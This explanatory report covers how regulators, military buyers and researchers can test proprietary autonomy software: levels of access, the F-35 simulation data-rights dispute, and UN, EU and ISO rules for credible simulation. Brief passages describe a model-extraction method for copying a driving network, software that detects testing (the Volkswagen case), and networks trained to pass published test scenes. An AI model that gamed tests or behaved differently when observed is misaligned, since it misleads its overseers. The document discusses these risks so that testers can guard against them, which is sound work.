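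Once a team has reproduced a failure, it can add the scene to its regular tests and check every later build for the same fault. These tests do little to reveal faults with other causes, because a simulator contains only what someone has modelled or recorded. Search methods can vary only the conditions the team has included. Reviewing the code and its assumptions can help to find missing conditions. The Ariane board recommended listing every assumption in the flight code about the values it would receive, then checking each one against the equipment's limits. Boeing's engineers found the thruster error by reviewing code for a phase of the flight that had not yet happened.

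## Who may run proprietary autonomy software, and on what terms

Boeing's engineers could review Starliner's code because it was their own. A regulator, a military buyer or a university that wants to check someone else's autonomy software usually has neither the code nor a copy of the production build. The conclusions they can draw depend on how much access the developer gives them and on what terms.

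### Why developers keep the build to themselves

The most obvious reason to restrict who may run the software is to protect trade secrets. Anyone who has the network weights can copy in minutes what took the developer years of driving and computing, and engineers can reverse-engineer compiled code with standard tools. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it generally lets people reverse-engineer a product they obtained lawfully. A developer that shares its build therefore needs a contract that forbids reverse engineering.

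An outsider can also copy some of the software's behaviour without having the file. This is called *model extraction*:

1. The outsider sends the software many inputs, such as simulated camera images, and records its outputs.
2. They train their own network to give the same outputs.
3. They look for inputs on which the copy is unsure, send those to the original and train again.

An outsider can learn a simple property of the software with very few queries. If a car brakes for any pedestrian closer than a fixed distance, and that distance is below 100 m, ten yes-or-no answers locate it to within 10 cm, because each answer halves the range. Copying a whole driving policy takes far more queries, but a legitimate test also produces a lot of data. A series of 3,000 ten-second scenes at ten images per second yields 300,000 pairs of images and commands, so the developer cannot tell from the number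 of queries whether an outsider is testing the software or copying it. The developer could allow only 100 scenes a day, but the series would then take a month. It could also return rounded outputs, but this might hide the small differences that decide whether a car brakes one frame later.

Sometimes the developer has no right to share the software, because the operating system, the map and the camera driver may belong to suppliers whose licences cover only use in the vehicle. The US Department of Defense described a similar problem with the F-35 fighter to Defense Daily in 2022. Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, cannot pass on the technical data for many components because their manufacturers own it.

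Military software may also be classified, in which case the tester needs cleared staff and a secure building as well as a licence.

The last reason is liability. An outsider might run the build with the wrong calibration and publish a collision that the real car would have avoided. A genuine failure could lead to a recall or become evidence in a lawsuit. Developers may therefore ask to see results before publication, and some software licences forbid users to publish test results at all. It is reasonable to let the developer correct errors, but if it can veto publication, the published passes are weak evidence because readers don't know how many failures it blocked.

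### Keeping the scenarios from the developer

The tester may also have reason to keep its test scenes secret. Suppose a regulator publishes 100 test scenes, and a build fails in 5% of scenes of this kind. The developer can train the network on the published scenes until it passes all 100, even if it still fails in 5% of others. The retrained build would have only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of passing 100 scenes it had not seen.

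Hidden scenes become less reliable as a test with repeated use. If the developer's own server runs the software, it receives every image and can store it. Even a list of passes and failures reveals some information about the scenes when a developer can submit many builds. Suppose 20 builds each truly pass 80% of scenes, and their results on the same 100 hidden scenes are independent. The best of them will pass about 87 on average, just as the best-scoring of 20 policies in a training simulator seems better than it is. The tester can limit the number of submissions and replace any scene it has to reveal for the developer to fix a fault.

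The developer and the tester can also exchange hashes before the test. The developer provides a hash of the build, and the tester provides a hash of each scenario file. If the tester later reveals a scenario that the software failed, the developer can check that nobody changed it after seeing the result, and the tester can check that the developer is investigating the same build.

If neither side will hand over its files, they can agree on a third party to hold both sets, or the developer can install a locked computer with no outside connection on the tester's premises. In military testing, the scenarios may contain intelligence about an enemy's radar and missiles, so the government has to control the place where the tests run.

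### Six levels of access

| Access | What the tester can vary | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | nothing | The developer's claim agrees with its own figures. |
| Witnessed test | scenes that the developer's rig can run | The build passed or failed the scenes that the tester watched. |
| Remote interface | simulated inputs, within the developer's limits | The software fails at a certain rate in the tester's own scenes, provided that the developer does not change it during the test. |
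| Compiled or encrypted package | inputs, timing, computer and number of runs | One fixed build fails at a certain rate, including in secret scenes. |
| Instrumented build | also the data that modules exchange | A particular module caused a failure. |
| Source code and weights | everything | A particular repair removes a failure. |

With *published results*, the tester cannot see what the developer left out. The build described earlier, which fails in 0.097% of pedestrian scenes, has about a 5% chance of passing all of 3,000 random scenes. If the developer runs ten such series and publishes only the best, the chance that it can report a perfect series rises to 43%. A developer can dispel this suspicion by announcing the number of runs and the pass criteria in advance.

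At a *witnessed test*, the tester can choose scenes on the day, such as a pedestrian who appears at 18 m instead of 20 m, and ask for 29 runs instead of one. But the developer owns the rig. If the rig supplies lists of confirmed objects instead of images, the build that waits five frames to confirm an object will skip that wait and pass. The tester therefore has to ask where the rig feeds data into the software, as well as watch the screen.

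A *remote interface* lets the tester send simulated sensor data to the developer's server and receive driving commands. The data is hard to send because an uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up 6.2 MB, so six cameras at ten frames per second produce about 3 gigabits per second. Compressing the images reduces this but changes the neural network's input. A round trip to a distant server can also easily take longer than the 33 ms that the car in the pedestrian scene has to spare, so the simulator has to wait for each reply. The test therefore cannot measure whether the onboard computer would have replied in time. The tester also has to trust that the server is running the build that ships.

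A *compiled or encrypted package*, such as a container or a Functional Mock-up Unit, solves several of these problems. The tester can keep the file, run it thousands of times on secret scenes, delay or drop its inputs, and rerun the old version after a new one arrives. Encryption protects the file in storage, but a computer has to decrypt the program to run it, so a developer with valuable weights may insist on supplying the software only on a locked onboard computer. Anyone who buys a car with driver-assistance software already has such a computer, but usually has no documented way to connect it to a simulator.

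Software can also detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software detected official emissions tests and fully controlled emissions only during those tests. A tester who has a software package can look for this behaviour by making the simulated inputs harder to tell from real ones and comparing the results with test drives.

An *instrumented build* also reports internal signals, so the tester can trace late braking to the rule that waits for five frames. But the extra reporting makes it a different build with different timing, so the tester should also run the failed scene on the locked production build.

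With *source code and weights*, the tester can change the five to a two, recompile the software and see whether the car stops. She can also calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the pedestrian's score, which helps her find images in which the detector misses the pedestrian. But she would probably need months to understand the source code, and she needs the developer's build tools to check that it produces the program in the car.

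The right level of access depends on the claim being tested. A compiled package is enough to disprove that the car always stops for a pedestrian at 20 m, because the tester needs only one reproducible collision. To support a claim that the car fails in fewer than 0.1% of scenes, she needs 3,000 random runs without a failure on an unchanged build, even if she has the source code.

### The licence for F-35-in-a-Box

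A dispute over the F-35 shows what can happen when a government needs a simulation of its own aircraft and disagrees with the manufacturer about the licence terms. Because a pilot makes the decisions, the aircraft's software is not mainly a learned controller, so the case is evidence about licences rather than neural networks.

Under US defence contracts, the contractor usually owns the software it writes, and the government receives a licence. The terms of that licence, called *data rights*, depend mainly on who paid for the development.

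| Who paid | Usual rights | What the government may do with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Government | unlimited rights | use it, change it and give it to anyone |
| Both | government purpose rights | use it freely within the government and give it to other companies for government work |
| Contractor | restricted rights | run it on a limited number of computers, with tight limits on copying and sharing |

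Government purpose rights typically become unlimited after five years, according to Defense Daily. The government and the contractor can also negotiate special terms. Software that a company sells to the public generally comes with the company's ordinary commercial licence.

The F-35 programme needed a simulation because open-air test ranges cannot reproduce enough enemy aircraft, missiles and electronic attacks at once. In the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), which the US Navy runs in Maryland, pilots fly against these threats from cockpits inside projection domes. *Lockheed And Pentagon Joust Over Lucrative F-35 Data Rights* (Trimble, Hudson and Bruno, 2019) describes how a module called F-35-in-a-Box replicates each of the aircraft's sensor systems and the *sensor fusion* software, which combines their readings into one picture. On the aircraft, sensor fusion is part of the operational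 flight program, so the module has to re-host it on laboratory computers. The government adds its own models of enemy aircraft, weapons and sensors.

The F-35 contract of October 2001 did not require Lockheed Martin to deliver this kind of simulation software. When the Navy later tried to add it to the contract, the company claimed that it had developed nine items entirely at its own expense and that the Navy's rights should be restricted. Officials called the items algorithms, but a list in a 2023 Defense Daily report includes a general software library, an audio item, a simulation interface, and test models and documentation for that interface.

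The Defense Contract Audit Agency examined Lockheed Martin's records and found no proof that the company alone had paid for the nine items. Trimble and colleagues write that the agency therefore decided the items belonged to the government. Defense Daily describes a narrower decision, that the Navy was entitled to government purpose rights. With those rights, the Navy could have given the software to another company for government work, although Lockheed Martin would still have owned it.

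Lockheed Martin appealed to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal for defence contracts, in October 2019 and refused to grant government purpose rights in the meantime. The programme office instead accepted special licence terms that restricted how the government could use, change, copy and disclose the nine items. The Navy later complained that these terms locked it in to Lockheed Martin as the only supplier.

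Once the case reached the board, the argument shifted from who had paid for the software to whether it was finished. The Navy argued that the software had not worked as it should and so did not count as "developed", even though the Navy planned to evaluate an aircraft with a simulator built around the same software. Lockheed Martin replied with a statement from James Gibbs, the main author of the software library, who said that he had tested the code himself and that the F-35 programme had used it for a decade. The company also said it had no duty to keep development records before May 2018, when the software became a deliverable.

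In December 2022, Judge Elizabeth Witwer rejected the Navy's request to decide the case without a hearing. She found a genuine dispute about whether the software was developed, and added that the Navy would not automatically win even if it was never developed. She wrote that a buyer who receives faulty software has remedies, but that it was unclear why a broader licence should be one of them. The ruling did not decide who was right about the funding.

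The two sides settled in April 2024, apparently before the board answered that question. The F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) announced that the armed services could run the simulation at their own facilities and begin adding current F-35 software to it. Air Force and Navy programmers could also help maintain the software on the aircraft. The office did not disclose the price, the new licence terms or what would happen to the appeal. According to Overt Defense's *F-35 Joint Program Office and Lockheed Martin Resolve Joint Simulation Environment Data* (2024), Lockheed Martin had previously insisted on licence fees for some of the algorithms.

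### How much the dispute delayed testing

The JSE was due to open in late 2017. In November 2019, the Pentagon's head of operational testing expected first use in July 2020, about two and a half years late. Lieutenant General Eric Fick, who ran the F-35 programme, told Congress that the dispute had held up the simulator. According to Host (2019), Fick said more specifically that it had delayed the first integration of F-35-in-a-Box.

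Lockheed Martin denied that the dispute was still causing a delay, according to Aviation Week's *Dispute Not Stalling F-35 Testing System, Lockheed Martin Says*. A December 2019 article, copied on sdquebec.ca, reports that the company had by then delivered its products, including the module with the nine disputed algorithms. In June 2022, the Department of Defense also said that testing did not depend on those algorithms.

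These accounts are easier to reconcile if the dispute delayed the start but the special licence then let the work continue. The simulator still needed another three years after July 2020. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, from the Pentagon's operational test office, reports that testers ran all 64 required trials in September 2023. This was seven months before the settlement, so the trials did not have to wait for one. DOT&E attributes some of the later delay to newly discovered deficiencies in the simulator. Even if the dispute caused all of the first delay, it probably explains less than half of the total delay of almost six years.

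The military's test agencies recommended the simulator for use, and the trials went ahead with 65 known deficiencies against its requirements. In its 2024 annual report, DOT&E credits the JSE with making adequate F-35 testing possible, because it could present dense threats that the open-air ranges could not. Readers outside the government cannot check how the deficiencies affected the results, because DOT&E issued its F-35 report in February 2024 as a classified document. The Pentagon approved full-rate production the following month.

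That report assessed an aircraft configuration called Block 3F, while its successor, Block 4, was already in development. A simulator needs a new copy of F-35-in-a-Box to test newer software, and the licence was again an obstacle. By July 2023, the Air Force had built a second simulator at Edwards Air Force Base in California and ordered the hardware, but it had no agreement with Lockheed Martin on the data for Block 4. Lieutenant Colonel James Petersen, whose squadron was setting up the simulator, told Defense One that installation depended on the licence and the software (*Data-rights fight may delay training on Air Force's new F-35 simulator*).

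The 2024 agreement removed that obstacle but did not guarantee a steady supply of F-35-in-a-Box. In its report on the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E says the programme had ordered only one more delivery after a software release due the next year, and calls this unacceptable. If the simulated copy is not updated when the aircraft's software changes, new trials will test a version that pilots no longer fly.

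### Who should pay for the rights

Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, argued in 2019 that a programme should decide early which information it needs, so that the main contractor cannot hold it "hostage" for decades. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall later called letting the contractor keep the F-35's data rights a "serious mistake".

Contractors also have reasons to resist sharing their software. Trimble and colleagues explain that contractors have traditionally absorbed early costs or bid low to win a weapons contract, expecting to earn the money back from upkeep, which accounts for about two-thirds of a programme's life. If the government wants the right to give the software to a competitor, the contractor may have to charge more at the start. A company that paid for a simulation tool itself could also reasonably object to giving it to rivals without extra payment.

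However, both arguments concern the right to change and share software, which testers do not always need. To run 64 trials, they need a working copy of the right version, permission to run it on their computers and a documented way to connect it to their threat models. They don't need to rewrite the sensor fusion code or give it to another manufacturer.

The main argument for buying rights to interfaces and test data instead of source code is that they let a government test software and switch suppliers, probably for less money. An *interface* defines what data a module receives and sends, in what units and how often. A government that may use and share that definition can connect one company's software to another company's simulator, or replace the software with a competitor's. Test data, such as scenarios, logs and verdicts, lets it run the same tests on the next version and compare the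 results. A contractor is likely to ask less for these rights because neither interfaces nor test data reveal in detail how its software works.

A buyer has to get even these rights into the contract early. The nine disputed F-35 items included an interface, its test models and its documentation. The dispute suggests several terms a buyer could ask for.

| What happened with the F-35 | Contract term that could prevent it |
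|---|---|
| The original contract did not include the simulation software. | The contractor delivers a runnable copy with every release. |
| The two sides disagreed about who had paid. | They list privately funded items before work begins, and the contractor keeps records from then on. |
| Special terms restricted use and disclosure. | The government and its test contractors may run the software at any approved site. |
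| Component makers owned their own data. | Suppliers accept the same testing terms. |

If the buyer doesn't get the source code and the contractor goes bankrupt or loses interest, nobody else can repair the software. The buyer may therefore want a third party to hold a copy of the code for that case. According to Defense Daily, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found that the Pentagon still had no comprehensive strategy for problems with intellectual property and single suppliers.

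### Black boxes and open architectures

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook addresses closed software, and uses "black box" mainly to mean a machine-learning component whose reasoning nobody can follow. Its example is a vision system that might recognise stop signs, or might have learned to stop the car whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. Reading the designers' code would not reveal which, because the patterns the network uses also depend on its training data.

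A better licence can therefore give testers weights that were kept secret, but it cannot make the network easy to interpret. Testers will still have to show it red awnings and red cars to find out whether it stops for them. The guidebook warns that testers who neglect this difficulty may be surprised in untested situations or trust a network that has overfitted its training data.

Two of its recommendations directly concern access. The first is continuous testing, which means testing each version throughout development and use. According to the guidebook, this keeps proprietary components predictable and safe even if nobody knows how they work inside. That claim is too strong, because a component can pass thousands of tests and still fail in rare cases or in kinds of scene that nobody tested. The guidebook acknowledges that contracts may not provide enough support for continuous testing,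 which was part of the problem with F-35-in-a-Box.

The second is an *open system architecture*, in which developers divide a system into modules connected by published, government-owned interfaces. US law requires this approach for major defence programmes. The guidebook expects it to help testers in three ways:

- They can connect the same recording and analysis tools to different systems.
- They can measure what goes into and comes out of a module that they cannot explain.
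- They can compare competing modules directly, because each has the same job.

It also recommends building connections for cognitive instrumentation into the architecture. A tester could then see more of the software's internal state without a special build from the developer. But this works only if the interface carries the right signals. Suppose a drone's autonomy module receives sensor data and outputs waypoints. If the drone flies towards a person, the recording shows a bad waypoint but not whether the module failed to detect the person or detected them and planned a bad route. To distinguish the two, the government has to require the module to output a list of detected objects as well, preferably before companies design their modules.

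The guidebook also lists drawbacks. Common interfaces can rule out an unusual but efficient design, and an enemy who learns them gains insight into the system. Modules can also depend on one another in hidden ways. For example, a planner may be tuned for one company's detector, which reports new pedestrians after two frames. A competitor's detector that sends the same type of message after four frames would fit the interface, but the car would brake too late. Each combination of modules therefore needs its own closed-loop tests.

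Uncrewed aircraft depend heavily on this approach because the company that builds the aircraft may not write the mission software that directs it. In its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, the US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters, and it selects the aircraft and mission software separately. The two communicate through a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. The Air Force has paired software from Collins Aerospace with a General Atomics aircraft and software from Shield AI with an Anduril aircraft. Each aircraft's own flight software keeps it stable, so the mission software can send higher-level commands without accounting for every detail of the controls. For uncrewed vessels, the Pentagon's guidebook cites a similar standard, the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture.

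A government laboratory can run two companies' compiled packages in the same simulated aircraft, against the same secret threats, and compare how often each completes the mission. The laboratory doesn't need either company's weights, and neither company has to show its code to the other. The comparison depends on the aircraft model, though. If one company trained its policy in a simulator with the same motor or engine model as the laboratory's, that policy will probably look better than it is.

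### What researchers lose by testing public software

University researchers can rarely get even a compiled package from a driverless-car company, so they mostly test software that anyone can download. Most of the defects described earlier were in Apollo, Autoware, PX4 and ArduPilot, whose code is public. The researchers could therefore record internal messages, patch suspected faults and publish what others need to repeat the work.

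Public autonomy software may differ greatly from the software that carries passengers, so test results from one may not apply to the other. For example, Apollo 7.0's planner has a fault that prevents a lane change when two lanes are 3.88 m apart, but another company's planner may have no such limit, or a worse one. A large commercial system may also have bigger networks, more sensors, more detailed maps and remote assistants, and faults can arise from how these interact. Testing the public projects could not have revealed Waymo's school-bus fault, which came from one release of Waymo's own software.

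Researchers also cannot tell how much they add to a company's own testing. If a search method finds ten faults in a public planner in nine hours, a commercial developer might already have found all ten with ordinary tests, or missed them for years.

The researchers' best reply is that they are developing methods, many of which work on any software. A search that changes a pedestrian's position and measures how close the car came to the pedestrian needs only the software's inputs and outputs, so a company can run it on its production build in an afternoon. The same is true of repeating runs to find flaky tests and of comparing two simulators. The researchers' search found failures in the PX4-based drone system that the developers' own tests had missed, which supports this argument.

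Methods that need internal data are harder to apply to other systems. SafePlanner relies on Apollo's internal messages to find the causes of failures, and DeFT relies on them to replay failures. Neither could do this with a sealed package, and an end-to-end network may have no planner messages to record.

openpilot is a useful exception because comma ships its driving network to customers and also publishes the weights. Researchers can therefore test a commercial network as it ships, though it handles a narrower task than a robotaxi does.

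A company and a university could test whether a method transfers to closed systems without the company sharing its code. The company would plant 20 known faults in copies of its production build, such as a five-frame confirmation rule or a camera angle that is wrong by one degree. It would give the researchers these copies as locked packages, mixed with unchanged ones, and the researchers would report which contain a fault. If they find 12 of the 20, the method's success rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, but the result would describe the commercial software itself, and the company would not have to reveal any real defect.

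## What regulators require before simulated results count

Regulators who approve driverless cars get most of their evidence from the manufacturer, and much of that comes from the manufacturer's simulator. They therefore ask for a *credibility assessment*, a documented check that a simulation is accurate enough for the claim it supports. For example, a simulator may be accurate enough to show which of two planners brakes earlier, but not to show that a car stops half a metre short of a pedestrian.

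### Assessing a simulation of the pedestrian scene

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver-assistance systems, has an annex on credibility assessment. Guidance on driverless vehicles from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has an appendix on it. For the pedestrian scene, a team could take these steps:

1. *State the claim.* A named production build stops without touching a pedestrian who appears 20 m ahead, at speeds of up to 15 m/s, in daylight on dry asphalt.
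2. *Describe the toolchain and its limits.* The team lists every program, model and computer that produces the result, and what they leave out, such as dirt on the lens or brakes that weaken when hot.
3. *Compare it with physical tests.* The team drives the car towards a dummy on a test track, simulates each run and compares where the two cars stop.
4. *Quantify the error.* It calculates how far the real car might travel beyond the simulated one.
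5. *Control versions.* It records the versions of the build and the simulator, and checks after each change whether the comparison still applies.
6. *Stay inside the validated range.* It counts only simulated runs in conditions that the physical tests covered.

For the fourth step, suppose the real car stops on average 0.1 m beyond the simulated one, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 m. If they follow a normal distribution, the team can calculate a margin that covers at least 95% of all such differences, with 95% confidence:

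margin = average difference + k × standard deviation

The factor k allows for the small number of tests and comes from statistical tables. In simulation, the correct build stops 0.5 m short of the pedestrian, which counts as a pass only if the margin is smaller than 0.5 m.

| Paired tests | k | Margin | Does the simulated pass count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.20 | 0.73 m | no |
| 10 | 2.91 | 0.54 m | no |
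| 20 | 2.40 | 0.46 m | yes |

The car and the simulator are equally good in all three rows. The extra track tests only reduce the team's uncertainty about the error.

The margin covers only errors that the track tests could reveal. If the dummy always wore a bright jacket, the tests are weak evidence about how well the simulator reproduces a pedestrian in dark clothes. The comparison can also go out of date when the team retrains the detector. The team can keep its braking measurements because the brakes haven't changed, but the new network may react differently to flaws in the simulated images.

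The validated range depends on combinations of conditions as well as on each condition separately. Track tests at 8 m/s on wet asphalt and at 15 m/s on dry asphalt do not validate the simulator at 15 m/s on wet asphalt. The simulator will still calculate a stopping distance for that case that looks as precise as the others.

Regulators have not settled how large the safety margin should be. In May 2026, experts met to discuss allowing virtual tests under other UN vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and auditors' skills among the points they still needed to agree on.

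### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that negotiates vehicle rules, adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. It adopted two because its member countries belong to different treaties.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
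| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Effect | Authorities approve vehicles, and countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals. | Each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the rules. |
| Position in November 2026 | draft, open to objections | established, with national steps to follow |

No. 185 is still legally a draft despite the June vote. The UN Secretary-General received the text on 28 July 2026, and the notification to member countries is dated 30 July. Those countries have six months from the notification to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation would count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, at the end of January 2027. It will not apply in countries that object, or in those that agree but give notice that they will not apply it yet.

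No. 26 gives each country more discretion. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that finds it cannot adopt the rules must notify the forum in writing and give the reason.

Both sets of rules require a manufacturer to combine virtual, track and road tests and to write a *safety case*, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, and that their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

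The forum's session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), describes rules that depend more on safety management, the safety case and reports from vehicles in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This approach makes sense for systems that drive in many different places, since a manufacturer could train its network to pass any fixed list of scenes, but it leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

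A driving system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, so whether it passes can depend on what the manufacturer assumes about that driver. Under draft guidance, manufacturers should explain how they apply this standard. In the pedestrian scene, a driver who takes 0.75 seconds to start slowing would hit the pedestrian at almost 10 m/s. The faulty build that waits for five frames hits them at almost 8 m/s, so it would meet the standard. If the manufacturer assumed a driver who takes 0.5 seconds, that driver would hit the pedestrian at about 6 m/s, and the same build would fail. A careful driver might also have slowed down before reaching the van.

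Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, similarly argues in its comments on the draft of No. 26 that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria.

### What an authority may request or run

A separate guidance document explains how to apply the two sets of rules and adds no obligations. The experts who wrote it sent it to the forum for its November 2026 session and planned for it to be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online archive of the negotiations. Proposals made during the drafting show how an approval could work, though they are not binding.

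An assessor can check the manufacturer's evidence with *confirmatory tests*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal under which the assessor may use the system description and the claims in the safety case to choose scenes. The tests may be virtual if they stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. This condition prevents misleading results, but it also restricts which scenes the assessor can test virtually. If the simulator has no model of wet asphalt, the assessor has to run the wet pedestrian scene on a test track.

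In April 2026, SAE, an engineering standards organisation, proposed that the authority also be able to point out situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests under agreed protocols, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The assessor could decide whether a tested scene needs variations. In the pedestrian scene, the assessor might ask for a pedestrian at 18 m, or one who appears from behind a hedge instead of a van.

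The assessor and the manufacturer may get different results. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the assessor gives the manufacturer any result that seems to break the rules, and the manufacturer repeats the test. If the manufacturer gets a consistent result, it develops a remedy. If not, they discuss the difference and agree on what to do next.

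In that procedure, the manufacturer needs to run the scene enough times to catch intermittent faults, which a single run can easily miss. Both sides should also record whether they tested the same build, or they may spend weeks discussing a difference caused by a configuration file.

The requirement for credible test environments should also cover re-hosted software. A manufacturer that runs a desktop build in simulation and seeks approval for the vehicle has to justify applying the desktop results to the vehicle, for example with back-to-back tests on the onboard computer.

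End-to-end networks make failures harder to investigate. In October 2026, Japan proposed that UN negotiators consider separate requirements for these networks. GlobalAutoRegs lists Japan's concerns, which include limited insight into the networks' decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the causes of an accident.

Access may also depend on who built the software. Britain has raised the idea of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier could sell it to several carmakers without a new assessment each time. It also warned that this might lead companies to withhold information from one another and could make legal responsibility unclear.

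### What happens after a software update

Every update creates a new build, so a strict rule would require the manufacturer to repeat every test after each update. If updates are frequent, this could delay urgent fixes. A lenient rule would let the manufacturer decide which changes require retesting.

A separate regulation, No. 156, already requires manufacturers to have a process for checking whether an update affects an approved system. In September 2026, a UN working party adopted amendments on software identification and updates to this regulation and to the cybersecurity regulation, No. 155, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). However, "system updates and thresholds" is still on the work list for the second phase of the driving rules, and the group responsible has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

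The size of a change would be a poor threshold. Gao and colleagues changed the weights of openpilot's network by 3.9%, and its average score in AlpaSim more than doubled. A different change of the same size could presumably make a network much worse. No one could have predicted Waymo's school-bus fault from the number of lines the update changed.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would cover training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as a way to avoid testing the AI in each product and re-approving model updates. An auditor could use it to check that a company reruns its tests after retraining. But a company can follow every step and still release a network that fails in eight scenes the old one handled correctly, as in the earlier example, so the approval authority would also need to see the test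 results, including the list of new failures.

A threshold based on behaviour would be more useful. For example, the manufacturer could run the old and new builds on a fixed set of scenes and a fresh random set, and notify the authority of any new collision. Changes to a sensor, the onboard computer or the area where the car drives should require new comparisons with physical tests even if the simulated results stay the same, because the simulator may no longer represent the vehicle.

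### The three levels of ISO/PAS 34506

The UN rules require credible simulations, and ISO/PAS 34506:2026, published in November 2026, gives companies and authorities a common method for assessing them. It is a *publicly available specification*, which ISO, the international standards organisation, can publish faster than a full standard. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that researchers at the University of Warwick and the Canadian transport ministry led the work.

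It assesses a simulation environment at three levels. In the pedestrian scene, each could reveal a different fault.

| Level | What an assessor might check | Fault that the check could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | whether the simulated and real cars stop in the same place | The simulated brakes are too strong. |
| Development process | how developers review and record changes to the simulator | Someone changed the road friction and nobody repeated the comparison. |
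| Usage | whether testers use the simulator for a suitable purpose | The testers supplied a list of confirmed objects, so the software never used the five-frame rule. |

The third level is particularly valuable because even an accurate simulator can produce worthless evidence, as in the last row.

The standard can support an application under No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. Qualifying a simulator does not show that a particular car is safe, so the manufacturer still has to run the right scenarios on the right build and report any failures.

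Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which contributed to the standard, told Highways News he hoped the standard would develop further to cover the latest simulation methods. Wayve's simulator, GAIA-3, is a world model, and such models are hard to qualify. An engineer can inspect a brake model's equations and compare them with measurements, but a world model may render one pedestrian accurately and distort the next.

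### The EU, the United States, Britain and China

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. An approval authority, or a test organisation working for it, assesses the system before sale. Until March 2026, the rules limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations per year.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that limit for automated valet parking, where a car drives itself to and from a parking space at up to 30 km/h. The authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can require extra scenes. One test places a small obstacle in eight positions, including behind a curve and at the top of a ramp. Another uses moving objects that start out hidden, like the pedestrian behind the van.

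The manufacturer selects the relevant scenes from the EU's list and specifies the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system that cannot detect a crawling toddler could therefore be tested with a larger dummy. The car still has to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, so the authority should ask why the manufacturer chose that size.

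In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts after the vehicles are on the road. It can then demand details of simulations, as it did after Waymo's school-bus incidents. A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA within five days and other crashes involving automated driving systems monthly.

The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance. It has proposed chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods and plans to accept comments until July 2027.

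| | Who runs the tests | Which software | What the authority can do before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | manufacturer, with confirmatory tests by an assessor | the system submitted for approval | audit the manufacturer, assess the safety case, run tests |
| EU rules | manufacturer and authority or its test organisation | the system submitted for approval | assess documents and tests, require extra scenes for valet parking |
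| United States | manufacturer | the manufacturer decides | no federal approval needed if the vehicle meets existing standards |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, but leaves much of the detail to later regulations. Britain belongs to the 1958 Agreement, so UN Regulation No. 185 could apply there too.

China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that China was basing its national rules on the draft of No. 26, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

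### Manufacturers that assess their own simulators

In all these systems, the manufacturer usually builds the simulator, chooses most of the scenes and writes the safety case for its own product. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent evaluation, which it suggested the agency or outside experts could provide. The risk is highest in the United States, where no federal authority has to review a safety case before a driverless car goes on sale.

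Supporters of the UN approach can reply that it includes three outside checks that cover different things: audits, confirmatory tests and reports from vehicles in service.

An audit can reveal that a company has no record of which simulator version it used, or that it reruns failed tests until they pass, but it is less likely to reveal that a brake model is wrong by half a metre. How much an audit reveals also depends on the auditor. When Switzerland asked which authorities need the competencies set out in No. 185, Britain replied that only those that grant approvals do. Countries that recognise an approval therefore rely on the expertise of the authority that granted it. Britain has also pointed out that No. 185 has no provision for assessing some of its requirements.

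Reports from vehicles in service can show what the simulator left out, such as the school-bus fault, but only after the software has put people at risk. Regulators can reduce that risk by collecting data on near misses. The European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes of ordinary cars. In that research, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because crashes are rare, a warning based on this distance could still produce many false alarms.

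Consumer Reports also wants companies to report how far their cars drive. Twelve violations in 2,000 encounters with school buses would be much more serious than twelve in 200,000.

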